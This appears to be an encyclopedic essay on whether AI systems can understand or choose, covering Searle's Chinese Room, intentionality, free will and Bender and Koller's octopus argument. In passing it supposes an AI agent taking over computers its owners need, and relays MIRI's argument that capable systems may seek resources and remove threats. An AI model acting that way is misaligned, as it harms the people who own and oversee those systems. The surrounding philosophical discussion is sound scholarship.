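# Whether AI can understand or choose, and whether that would make it a competitor to people

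## What it would mean for a machine to understand, choose or compete with people

People asked whether a machine could think before computers existed. Gottfried Leibniz (1646–1716) imagined a thinking machine as large as a mill and argued that a visitor would find inside it only parts pushing one another and nothing that explained perception. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test of whether a computer can pass for a human in typed conversation, and said that people should grant that it is intelligent if it can. The philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) argued in 1980 that a computer could pass such a test without understanding anything.

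The dispute has since gained practical importance, because people now ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems could act against them or take their jobs. Some philosophers think Searle's answer settles this question too. They argue that a machine that understands nothing wants nothing, and so can never be more than a tool. Their opponents hold that machines can understand and choose, or that a machine can compete with people whether or not it understands or chooses. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides use a few words differently.

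### Symbols and what they are about

Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for manipulating them, regardless of what they stand for. Semantics is what the symbols mean or refer to. A program that puts words into alphabetical order needs only syntax. It stores each letter as a number (98 for "b", 112 for "p"), compares the numbers and places "bread" before "poison". It doesn't use the meaning of either word, so it would sort invented words just as well.

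Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality". In *Intentionality*, Speaks (2007) gives the examples of a name, a belief about the weather in South Bend, the lines on a map and the needle of a car's fuel gauge. The term has little to do with intending to act, because an intention is just one kind of state that is about something, as is a belief.

On the usual view, a person's belief that the room is at 30 degrees is about the temperature in its own right, which makes its intentionality original. A thermometer's reading of 30 has only derived intentionality, because it is about the temperature only through the people who marked the scale and those who consult it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *intentionality as the mark of the mental* treats the sentences in a book the same way, since writer and reader give them their meaning.

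The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports two opposite objections to the distinction. Fred Dretske and others take aboutness to be a matter of information, and on that view the mercury carries information about the heat whether or not anybody looks. Daniel Dennett held that all intentionality is derived, including that of human beliefs. He used the term "intentional stance" for explaining and predicting a system's behavior by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. A person playing against a chess program takes this stance when they expect it to defend its queen because it "wants" to win. For Dennett, such ascriptions are tools for prediction and don't describe an intrinsic property of the program or of a human opponent.

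The term "grounding" covers any causal connection between symbols and the things they stand for, such as perception or action. Externalist theories of meaning require grounding. They hold that a state in a brain or a computer represents kiwis because it has the right causal connection to kiwis. Internalist theories don't require it, because they hold that the state gets its meaning from its links to other states in the same system, such as the ones for "bird" and "flightless". Searle accepted neither kind of theory.

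### How a language model writes and acts

A language model is a neural network (a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, or weights) that developers train to predict the next piece of text. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes the process. The model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and returns a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next in a huge body of text. The standard measure of error is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the true next token. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives an error of 4.6. To write, the software picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by probability,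 adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly, which changes the same weights that hold what the model learned before.

An agent is a system that pursues goals by acting on its surroundings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on a language model as the model plus a "harness", which is ordinary code around it. The harness puts the task into the model's input and reads the output. If the output contains a command, such as one to search a database, the harness carries it out and feeds the result back in. The loop then repeats without a person steering each step. Access to tools can greatly improve a model's results. Lin cites GeneGPT, which gave a language model access to genetics databases. Each call to the model was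 still next-token prediction, but the system scored 0.83 on a test of questions about genes, while models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

A supporter of Searle can point out that tokens enter the model as numbers, just as letters enter the sorting program. A critic can reply that billions of sentences shaped the model's weights, while a fixed sorting rule has no such history. Both descriptions are accurate, and which one bears on understanding depends on what "understanding" means.

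### Three senses of "understand"

Suppose a system correctly answers that a puddle will freeze overnight at minus five degrees. A person who concludes that the system understands freezing may mean that it reliably gets such questions right across many situations and wordings. Lin calls this functional understanding, "roughly, the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks", and finds a good deal of it in current models within limited domains.

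The person may instead mean that the system has internal states that represent the subject matter. Something in it would then stand for the temperature, and changing that state would change the answer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models have such states, citing internal features that bring different descriptions of one thing under a single representation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a researcher may be able to read information out of a model's states even though the model does not use it. A match between inner states and outer facts also does not prove that the states represent those facts.

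Understanding can also mean conscious grasp, the experience of seeing what a sentence means. Searle came to tie understanding closely to consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can reject this link, since a program might understand without being conscious, and a robot might have the consciousness of a dog without understanding language. According to Tufts Now's *Can AI Be Conscious?*, Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, told a symposium in October 2025 that language models do superhumanly well on tests, but that he would still not call them conscious because he sees no self-sustaining activity in them.

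The three senses of understanding don't always occur together in people either. A student can have the right picture of how water freezes and still fail the exam, while another passes by memorising last year's answers. A high score is therefore at best indirect evidence of representation, and even weaker evidence of experience. The psychologist Steven Pinker suspects that part of the dispute is merely about the English word "understand", which people hesitate to use outside stereotypical conditions.

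### Three demands on choice

A thermostat turns the heating on when the room gets cold, but hardly anyone would say it chose to. People who explain why not tend to say that choosing requires one or more of three things.

To count as choosing, a system may have to compare possible actions and their consequences before it acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* first considers a weaker requirement, the ability to select an action as a means of fulfilling some desire. It objects that some animals have this ability, although nobody holds them morally responsible. Those animals do not reflect on their alternatives or on the long-term results.

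A harder requirement is that the system could have done otherwise. Philosophers use the term "alternative possibilities" for the different actions an agent could take in the same situation. Determinism is the thesis that a system's full state at one time, together with its laws, fixes every later state, which seems to rule out such alternatives. Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Many of them argue that "she could have stayed at home" means "she would have stayed at home if she had wanted to", which can be true even in a deterministic world. Incompatibilists hold that free will requires more than one possible future given exactly the same past and laws of nature. Determinism is easier to picture in a computer than in a brain, but if it is true of the physical world, it applies to both.

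Finally, the aims behind the action should be the agent's own. Harry Frankfurt argued that this depends on people's desires about their desires. A man may want a candy bar and also want not to want it, and an addict who acts on a craving he rejects is not acting freely. Critics replied with a case in which someone secretly implants a desire in a person, who then deliberates normally and acts on it, yet the choice still seems unfree. A machine that got its aims from its developers resembles this victim, but it also resembles a child who got his aims from his parents and his genes, and the comparison alone does not show which resemblance matters.

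Whatever its origin, an aim must also make a difference to what the agent does. A state is a difference-making cause if, in relevantly similar circumstances, the effect occurs when the state is present and does not occur when it is absent. For example, the position of a light switch, unlike its colour, is a difference-making cause of the light being on. One of the philosopher Christian List's three conditions for free will is that an agent's mental states cause its actions in this way.

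### Tools and competitors

A system is a tool if people set its aims and decide how to use it, and it pursues no aim against them. Writers on AI often fail to distinguish two meanings of "competitor". A competitor in a conflict pursues its aims in ways that harm people, as an agent would if it took over computers that their owners needed. In the market, a competitor does work that people would otherwise be paid to do.

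Automatic lifts competed with lift attendants in the market and replaced them, although the lifts were only tools with no aims of their own. Building owners installed them to save wages. AI systems could likewise take people's jobs even if they are only tools, so job losses would not show that the systems want anything.

### The argument and its converse

The case for the view that machines can only ever be tools runs as follows.

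1. Programs are only syntactic: they operate on symbols by their form.
2. Syntax by itself does not give semantics.
3. Without semantics a system has no beliefs or desires.
4. Without beliefs or desires it makes no choices.
5. So a machine cannot compete with people on its own account.

Searle argued for the opening two steps in a book of 1984 and supported the claim about syntax with the Chinese Room, in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols that he cannot read. He drew a conclusion about danger too: MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) quotes him as dismissing the prospect of superintelligent computers that rise up on their own. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on the dangers of advanced AI and disagrees with him.)

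Critics have disputed most steps of this argument. Some object to the step about programs because a running computer, unlike a list of formal rules, is a physical system with causes and effects. Both internalists and externalists about meaning think that causal connections of the right sort can supply semantics. Anyone who follows Dennett will grant that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them predicts its behaviour well. David Chalmers takes a position in between and, as Tufts Now reports, credits language models with "quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires". The last step also relies on an unstated premise, that nothing competes on its own account unless it makes choices. This premise is close to true by definition if pursuing an aim means having a desire and acting on it, but it may well be false if a system only has to keep steering events towards some outcome and work around obstacles.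 If any step fails, the argument no longer proves its conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true.

A separate, converse claim is that a machine that did understand and choose would be a competitor. This claim underlies stories in which a computer wakes up and turns on its makers. Pinker rejects it, in a passage that MIRI quotes, because "being smart is not the same as wanting something". MIRI replies that very different final goals can give a capable system the same reasons to gather resources and remove threats.

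The table sets out the possibilities for competition in conflict, with familiar examples in place of machines.

| | Competes with people | Does not compete with people |
|---|---|---|
| Understands and chooses | An enemy general | A colleague who shares their aims |
| Does neither | An invasive weed in a wheat field | A sorting program |

A machine that competes without understanding, like the weed, would disprove the claim that machines need understanding to compete. A machine that understands without competing, like the colleague, would disprove the converse, that any machine that understands also competes. Either kind of machine could exist without the other, so one claim, both or neither could be true.

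It is easier to tell whether a machine competes with people for jobs, because that doesn't depend on its having a mind. Automatic lifts replaced lift attendants without understanding anything. A machine with a full mental life would not replace human workers if it cost more than they did or if no employer wanted it.

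## The Chinese Room: can following rules amount to understanding?

Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale built programs that answered questions about stories, including stories about visits to restaurants. Suppose a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but a program of Schank's kind could answer "no" because it had a stored description of how restaurant visits usually go. Some AI researchers held that a computer with the right program literally understands such a story, and that the program also explains how people understand it. Searle (1980) called this view "strong AI" and argued against it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He had no objection to "weak AI", the view that computers are useful for testing theories of the mind.

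### The story and the argument

Searle imagines being locked in a room. He knows no Chinese and doubts that he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese. People outside pass him a large batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. They then pass him a third batch with more English rules for choosing which Chinese symbols to pass back out. He identifies every symbol by its shape alone, which is all that "formal" means here. He doesn't know that the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, or that they call his output answers and the rules a program.

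With good enough rules and enough practice, his answers in Chinese become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories in English, and he answers questions about those just as well. He understands the English stories but nothing of the Chinese ones, even though he has the whole program. A computer running that program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand the Chinese stories either, not even as poorly as he understands German.

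In his book of 1984 he gave the argument a formal shape, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out as follows.

1. Programs are purely formal (syntactic).
2. Human minds have mental contents (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantic content nor suffices for it.
4. So programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

Searle uses the room to support the third premise. The other two need less support, since programs are formal by his definition and hardly anyone denies that minds have contents. The room is his counterexample to the view that enough syntax, of the right complexity, brings meaning with it. It has all the syntax that view could require and, as far as he can tell, no meaning.

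### The man who memorises the rulebook

Searle presented the thought experiment at several universities before publishing it, and he printed the objections he heard there with his answers. The most common was the systems reply, which holds that the man is only one part of a larger system that includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols. The philosopher Georges Rey compares him to a computer's central processor, which nobody expects to understand the story, just as nobody expects a single neuron to. On this view, the whole system understands Chinese, so the man's ignorance of it is irrelevant.

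Searle answers by supposing that the man memorises the rules and the symbols, does all the calculations in his head and leaves the room. The whole system is now inside him, but he still can't tell which symbol stands for a hamburger. Searle concludes that the man doesn't understand Chinese, and neither does the system, "because the system is just a part of him".

Searle argues that because the man doesn't understand Chinese and the system is part of him, the system doesn't understand Chinese either. This infers that a part lacks a property because the whole lacks it, which is not valid in general. A house isn't roadworthy, but the car in its garage may be. The philosopher Jack Copeland gives an example closer to the mind, in which parts of a cricketer's brain solve the equations for catching a ball, although the cricketer may be hopeless at equations. Understanding might be an exception,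 so that nothing inside a person can understand what the person does not. But Searle would have to defend that principle separately, because his story is only about the man.

The philosopher David Cole makes the point with different questions. Searle's examples are about a stranger in a restaurant, so it is easy to overlook whose answers they are. If the people outside ask in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the replies won't give Searle's height or his breakfast. The same program might also answer in Korean, with different memories and opinions, and deny knowing any Chinese. Cole concludes that if running the program produces any understanding, it belongs to someone other than the man who runs it. Defenders of this "virtual mind" reply compare the understander to a video game character, who has abilities the console lacks. David Chalmers similarly suggests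 that the room may hold two mental systems in one physical space.

Searle anticipated the objection that the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replied that the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". That is certainly all the man knows about the Chinese symbols. But the two sides disagree about whether the subsystem knows more, so Searle can't use this description as evidence.

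Searle also accuses his critics, with some justice, of assuming what they need to prove. He says their only reason for believing that the system understands Chinese is that it gives the right answers, when the dispute is about whether right answers are enough. He adds that a stomach also has inputs and outputs, and that somebody could describe its digestion as running a program, so if these were enough for a mind, the stomach would have one.

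Rey answers that functionalists, who define a mental state by its causal role rather than by what it is made of, never judged a system by its input and output alone. They also consider what happens in between. Rey sketches a system that perceives, draws inferences and makes decisions based on its goals and its representations of the world. A stomach does none of this, and neither does a system that only looks up replies in a conversation manual.

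The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose is unconvinced by these replies. He finds it very implausible that a disembodied understanding could accompany a person's calculations without affecting that person's own consciousness. Many readers will agree, but this is a judgement of plausibility, and Searle presented his rejoinder as a proof. The memorised rulebook does show that a program doesn't confer understanding on whoever carries it out. That refutes strong AI if strong AI means that any system running the program, including a person, comes to understand Chinese, but it leaves open whether running the program brings about something that understands.

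### Robots, simulated brains and other people

According to the robot reply, the man lacks understanding because he has never connected the symbol for a hamburger with a hamburger. Its proponents would put the computer inside a robot with a television camera and limbs, so that it could see, walk about and hammer nails. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he sends out drive the motors, but he doesn't know that, and they are all still squiggles to him. He also remarks that people who give this reply have already conceded that symbol manipulation isn't enough by itself, since they want to add causal links to the world.

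Many of Searle's critics readily concede that running the right program isn't enough for having beliefs. The philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed in 1980, but thought Searle was wrong about robots. He argued that a causal link between the robot's symbols and the world may be the wrong sort if it passes through a little man in the robot's head, but that it doesn't follow that every such link is. Fodor admitted that nobody yet knew which links were the right ones, and philosophers still argue over what grounding requires and whether text could provide it. The operator's ignorance also matters less in the robot case than Searle thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if the robot smashed up Tokyo while Searle followed his rules without knowing what it was doing, he would not be the one committing the acts.

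Other critics suggested a program that simulates a Chinese speaker's brain neuron by neuron. In reply, Searle replaces the computer with a huge network of water pipes, in which every connection corresponds to a synapse. The man opens and closes the valves, and Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He argues that the simulation copies the pattern of neuron firings but not the power of real neurons to produce meaning.

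In the original story, Searle could report that he himself didn't understand. Nobody can report on behalf of the pipes, so the conclusion now depends on a feeling that plumbing can't understand. Paul and Patricia Churchland, who agree that Searle's original room understands nothing, warned against trusting such feelings. They describe a man who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no glow and wrongly concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. He sees nothing because the frequency of the waves he makes is far too low for anyone to see.

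The best answer to Searle's plumbing example is to imagine replacing the brain gradually. Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, imagined surgeons swapping a person's neurons one at a time for chips with the same inputs and outputs. He wrote that, on Searle's view, the person would probably go on talking as before but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. In a later version, a man called Otto has a disease that destroys his neurons, and Searle operates the replacements by radio from inside the Chinese Room. Otto's behaviour never changes. At what point does he stop understanding, and could he notice? Searle can consistently say that Otto's understanding gradually disappears, but then it can vanish without changing anything Otto says or does, including his answer when asked whether he still understands.

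According to the other minds reply, people judge that others understand Chinese from their behaviour, so they should judge a computer that behaves just as well the same way. Searle answers that he was asking what people have when they understand, not how anyone knows that they do. He says it can't be just computation and output, because those can exist without understanding. This answer works only if the Chinese Room has already shown that they can. Some critics add that natural selection acts on behaviour, so if a mere symbol processor could behave exactly like a creature that understands, selection could never have favoured understanding over processing. A supporter of Searle can fairly reply that understanding may be how brains happen to produce clever behaviour, even if another mechanism could have produced it too.

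Searle agreed that a robot with a simulated brain and fully human behaviour would persuade him that it had a mind, if he knew nothing else about it. People credit dogs with minds because their behaviour makes no sense otherwise and because dogs are made of similar stuff to us. But if he learned that a formal program accounted for everything the robot did, he would regard it as an ingenious dummy. For Searle, knowing that a system works by syntax outweighs any behavioural evidence, so he needs the third premise to be true regardless of how people react to the story.

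### Whether a computer computes in its own right

Searle later decided that he had conceded too much in the Chinese Room argument by assuming that a computer at least has syntax. In his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he denies even this. A carburettor can be brass or steel but has to produce a certain physical effect, whereas a computer only needs states that someone can treat as 0s and 1s. Those states might be 4 volts and 7 volts, the positions of cogs, or, in the philosopher Ned Block's example, cats straining at leashes to get at mice. Searle argues that physics alone never makes anything a 0, because an observer has to assign that role. He claims that the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same form as the program.

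*Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996) distinguishes Searle's later argument from the Chinese Room. The Chinese Room was about whether a machine's symbols mean anything, whereas he now doubts that a machine has symbols at all unless someone interprets it as having them.

The main reply is that running a program requires a specific causal structure, which walls don't have. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, develops this reply against Hilary Putnam, who had argued in more detail for a similar conclusion. In Putnam's example, an abstract machine only alternates between two states, A and B. Over seven minutes, a rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, so one can label whatever states it passes through in minutes one, three, five and seven "A", and the rest "B". Under these labels the rock has gone through ABABABA, just as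 the machine would.

Chalmers objects that the labels record only the states the wall actually went through. A system runs a program only if, for every rule "from P go to Q", being in a physical state that counts as P would cause it to enter one that counts as Q. This includes rules that are never used on a particular occasion. A laptop meets this requirement, since a different letter would have appeared if the user had pressed "k" instead of "j". The wall does not meet it, because a slight draught could have ruined the pattern.

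This isn't quite enough for the simplest machines, as Chalmers himself shows. A rock containing a reliable clock and a dial with many settings would still count as running every such machine that takes no input. In *On implementing a computation*, Chalmers (1994) therefore developed his account for machines whose overall state has many parts, each matched to a separate part of the physical system. He maintains that running such a machine is a substantial fact about a thing, and that Searle's criticism fails.

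Searle anticipated this, saying in the address that a stricter definition of computation would probably exclude the wall but wouldn't solve the deeper problem that syntax depends on an observer. The philosopher John Preston reads him as making two separate arguments, and notes that Searle considered the one about observers more fundamental. On that argument, the laptop's causes and effects may exist whether or not anyone observes them, but they count as symbols only if someone interprets them that way.

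Even if Searle is right about that, it is far from clear that it helps him. Someone who thinks machines can understand can accept that a machine's symbols are symbols only to an observer, as long as its causal structure is real and meaning comes from causal structure. The stronger claim is also in tension with the original argument. If nothing has syntax except relative to an observer, then "the computer has only syntax" doesn't describe what is inside the computer. Inside it are voltages that cause other voltages, and Searle can't settle whether such causes can produce meaning by pointing out that syntax isn't semantics. He was less dogmatic than the wall example suggests. In The New York Review of Books, he allowed that someone might yet give a clear sense to the question of whether brains are intrinsically computers.

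Chalmers parodies the three-premise argument by reasoning that recipes are syntactic, syntax doesn't suffice for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe doesn't suffice for making a cake. The parody works because following a recipe is a physical process with physical results. But a supporter of Searle can reply here too. A recipe specifies its ingredients, and flour and butter make a cake crumbly, whereas a program doesn't specify the material it runs on. If understanding is like crumbliness, it depends on the material.

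### Consciousness and the causal powers of brains

Searle thought that the material matters. A computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and one of lactation produces no milk, so he saw no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. He regarded intentionality as a biological phenomenon caused by certain brain processes. He allowed that Martians with different chemistry might have minds, and called this an empirical question, like whether something other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. But he held that anything that produces a mind must have causal powers equal to the brain's.

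He never says which powers these are. The philosopher Margaret Boden objected that, as far as anyone understands how brains support minds, the biochemistry matters because of the information it carries. Some simulations, unlike the rainstorm, are also the real thing. A game of chess between two simulated players is a game of chess. Chalmers proposes that a simulation of a thing is a real instance of it when being that kind of thing depends only on how the parts affect one another. Being wet depends on more than that. Searle and the functionalists disagree about whether understanding does too, and neither example can settle the question.

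The AI pioneer John McCarthy had written that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle thought this result refuted any theory that implied it, because such a theory couldn't distinguish minds from other things. He wanted the line between the mental and the non-mental to depend on facts about the system, not on how an observer views it. In his later work he drew that line at consciousness, arguing that a state has original intentionality only if it is at least potentially conscious. A belief about rain qualifies even while the person who holds it is thinking of something else, because it could come to mind. Marks on a page and the states of a computer don't qualify. By 2010 he was describing the Chinese Room as a demonstration that running a program isn't sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality".

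Dennett thought that this confused being unable to get meaning out of syntax with being unable to get awareness of meaning out of it. The distinction matters because the man in the room can reliably report that he has no experience of grasping what the Chinese symbols mean. He can tell much less reliably whether some state in the system represents hamburgers, because people can't find that sort of thing out by introspection even about their own brains. So the story supports the conclusion that running a program doesn't give conscious understanding to the person who runs it better than it supports any conclusion about representation.

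### A rulebook that nobody wrote

Schank's team put the program's knowledge of restaurants in by hand. A language model's "rulebook" is its weights, which no person wrote or can read through. Some critics think this difference defeats Searle's argument. The Churchlands and Andy Clark were already saying around 1990 that Searle was right about programs like Schank's but wrong about neural networks.

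In *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* (2026), Chang-Eop Kim argues that the Chinese Room story owes its force to a picture of the machine that was accurate in 1980 but isn't now. Kim doesn't claim to refute Searle or to show that AI systems understand. In the story, a designer writes the rules in advance, and each symbol is an isolated token, so "mountain" and "river" have no systematic relation to each other. The man in the room also can't tell whether he is handling a question about emotions or one about geography. Kim argues that trained networks differ on both counts. They place related words near each other, and their reports about their own processing sometimes have a causal connection to what is going on inside them. They can also develop methods their makers didn't expect. For example, a small network that researchers trained to do clock arithmetic found a technique from Fourier analysis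 that nobody had given it.

Kim would replace the yes-or-no question with three dimensions of understanding: capturing the structure of the world, having access to one's own states, and subjective experience. The man in the room has plenty of experience but almost nothing on the other two dimensions. A language model may be closer to having those two with little experience. This fits the suspicion that the man was the wrong one to ask about understanding. A language model's weights still resemble the pages of the rulebook in that they normally stay fixed while people use it, but the rules differ in where they came from and how much structure they contain.

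In Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, the writer Robert Wright argues that language models have the semantics that Searle said computers lack. He asks the reader to plot animals on a graph by deadliness and speed. A rattlesnake might be at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10). The rattlesnake is then about 3.2 units from the scorpion and 7.3 from the tiger, so distance on the graph reflects how alike the animals are. A language model builds a similar map with thousands of dimensions during training and uses it to produce its answers. Neither Searle's man nor his rulebook has such a map. Wright answers the objection that the map only relates words to other words by pointing to models that also process images. Such a model can recognise an apple through a phone's camera and suggest a dessert.

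Wright declares the argument dead too quickly. He defines understanding as the use of information structures that work like those behind human understanding, and he sets experience aside because nobody can check it. The definition is reasonable, and language models do have some understanding by it, but Searle would not accept it. Wright defends his choice by saying that the 1980 paper never mentions consciousness, but Searle writes there that chemical principles other than ours might produce "consciousness, intentionality, and all the rest of it". Searle's answer to the robot reply also covers the phone's camera, which gives the program more numbers to do arithmetic on.

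Searle's defenders can say the same about the whole network. He wrote that his argument applied to any simulation of the mind on a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer), and that "whatever purely formal principles you put into the computer" would not be enough for understanding. A list of weights is such a principle. The man in the room could work from a ledger of all the weights in a language model. He would look up the numbers for the incoming symbols, multiply and add as instructed, and find the number of the next symbol to send out, all without learning any Chinese. If the model had a billion weights and used each of them once per token, he would need a billion multiplications per token, which would take about 32 years at one a second. Dennett thought that speed was essential to intelligence, so by his standard the room would be far too slow to be intelligent.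 The philosopher Tim Maudlin replies that slowness doesn't rule out thinking.

This defence succeeds against the idea that networks aren't programs in Searle's sense. Copeland points to a possible exception, since mathematicians have proved that some networks with infinitely precise weights can compute things a Turing machine can't. Language models run on ordinary digital hardware with rounded numbers, so the exception doesn't apply to them. The premise that programs are formal covers learned rules too.

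However, the ignorance of the man with the ledger, like that of the man with the rulebook, doesn't show that nothing in the calculation represents hamburgers. It was easier to believe that nothing did when the rules were a list of arbitrary pairings. Training may also matter because of the history it gives a system's states. Fred Dretske came to hold that a state has genuine content only if it has the right history, through natural selection or learning. An adding machine fails this test because its builders arranged everything for their own purposes, but a system that acquired its states by learning could apparently pass. On a theory like Dretske's, whether the rules were learned or written by a designer could therefore determine whether the system's states have genuine content, even if the man would follow exactly the same steps.

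### Machines that are not merely programs

At the end of his paper, Searle argues that a machine could think, but not solely because it runs the right program. He says a machine could "obviously" think, since people are machines of that kind. An artificial machine could too, if it had a nervous system sufficiently like ours, and perhaps if it worked on other chemical principles. He grants that even a digital computer could think, in the sense that human beings think and also count as running any number of programs.

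Some critics told Searle that engineers would one day build devices with whatever causal powers the brain has. He objected only that this made strong AI trivial by redefining it as anything that artificially produces a mind. So the Chinese Room is no argument against such devices, and it doesn't show that even present-day chips lack the relevant powers. Searle says that stones, toilet paper and water pipes are "the wrong kind of stuff", but without an account of what the right stuff does, this is only a conviction, as it would be if he said it of chips. Getting from "programs don't suffice for understanding" to "this machine understands nothing" requires the further premise that the machine has nothing except its program to understand with.

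The argument also sets no limit on what a machine can do. The story depends on answers that nobody can tell from a native speaker's, and Searle explicitly says that a system can have human capacities in some area without any intentionality. The robot he imagines sees, walks and hammers nails but has no mind. If such a machine is harmless, the Chinese Room does not explain why. Searle offered a reason only in 2014, when he reviewed a book about superintelligence.

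## The octopus: can meaning be learned from text alone?

Unlike Searle's man, who is given his rules, a language model has to extract its own from text. This raises a different question, which is whether a system that starts out knowing nothing of a language could learn what its words mean by reading enough of it. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that it could not. They thought their colleagues were too quick to say that BERT and GPT-2, the best-known language models of the time, understood what they read.

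### Two islanders and an octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, who can't visit or see either island, taps the cable. He knows no English, but he is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time he can predict how B will answer A. Then he gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts replying in B's place.

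When A makes small talk about her day, the octopus replies with the kind of thing B used to say, and A suspects nothing. Next she invents a coconut catapult and sends B instructions for building one. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" and "rope" refer to, but he has often seen B answer similarly worded messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so he sends that, and A may well be satisfied. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs B to tell her how to make a weapon. The octopus has no idea what she means and can't help. When Bender and Koller tried a similar plea on GPT-2, it returned "You're not going to get away with this!"

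Suppose A also writes often about Cambridge, the English city where she was a student. The octopus learns that "Cambridge" appears with "river", "bicycle" and "college", and he can send back a passable remark about missing the river. But if someone gave him photographs of ten cities, he couldn't pick out Cambridge. Bender and Koller argue that any meaning in his messages comes from A, who assumes she is talking to a person with something to say and interprets the words accordingly.

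### How much depends on the definition

Bender and Koller use "form" for the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or the bytes in a text file. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, and represent it as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent, something a speaker can use *e* to get across. For example, "Is there a late train to Cambridge?" can be paired with the intent to find out whether one can still reach that city tonight. Understanding a sentence means getting from *e* to the right *i*. Bender and Koller also recognise a standing meaning, the part that stays constant across all uses of an expression, but that too has to connect language to things outside it.

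Under this definition, a learner can't work out meaning from text alone, because text contains expressions but not the intents they are paired with. Adding more text doesn't supply the intents. Critics have therefore focused on the definition. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) observes that, on Bender and Koller's terms, systems that deal only with form fail to understand by definition. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) finds the proof convincing under some mainstream definitions of meaning but not under others. It also criticizes other researchers for citing the proof as if it had exposed a fault in particular models, which better engineering might fix, when the proof concerns what is possible in principle.

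Bender and Koller's example from programming shows how hard it is to keep information about meaning out of training text. They imagine a model that trains on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but never sees a program's inputs or outputs. They say it would be absurd to expect this model to run a program. Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify the output a piece of code should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller accepted that a system could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them, which they counted as partial grounding. Ordinary prose contains similar material, such as a guidebook's directions to turn left at the station, followed by a description of what readers will see when they do.

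Bender and Koller also predict that the octopus will give himself away when someone needs practical help, and this prediction doesn't depend on the definition. It has held up badly for language models, since people can now ask a chatbot about bears and sticks and get sensible advice. Chatbots aren't a clean test, because they get further training after learning to predict text, and because they have read what a great many people wrote about bears, whereas the octopus had two correspondents. But Bender and Koller had said that the amount of text was irrelevant, because people constantly find new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. That would follow if he could only store replies, but they say themselves that he can also generalise from patterns.

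Bender and Koller considered one result that might count against their conclusion. Some systems had begun to learn translation from separate texts in two languages, without paired sentences. If these systems ever matched ordinary translation systems, they wrote, that would seem to contradict their conclusion, and the surprising consequence might be that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Anyone who keeps the definition fixed can respond to every later success in the same way, by concluding that the task doesn't require understanding. The argument is then little help in predicting what a text-trained system will be able to do.

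### A dictionary with no way out

The psychologist Stevan Harnad had already named this difficulty in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. The learner looks up a word, finds a string of unfamiliar characters, looks those up and finds more of the same. Harnad calls this difficult but not hopeless, since cryptologists have deciphered ancient languages using a language they already spoke and their knowledge of the world. But he thinks the task would be impossible for someone with no first language, and he compares that person's task to that of a purely symbolic program. For example, a dictionary might define "Cambridge" as a city on the Cam, and "Cam" as the river at Cambridge.

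Not every word needs its own link to the world. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) notes that a reader can escape the circle of definitions by already knowing enough of the defining words, and asks how many that takes. Harnad proposes that these starting words get their meaning through the senses. The senses first produce "iconic" representations, rough copies of what reaches the eye or ear, which let a creature judge how alike two views are. From these it learns "categorical" representations, which keep only the features that separate, say, horses from donkeys. The names of such categories are the first grounded symbols, and sentences can combine them to describe new things. A person who can recognise rivers, bridges and towers can learn from a description what to look for in Cambridge without having been there.

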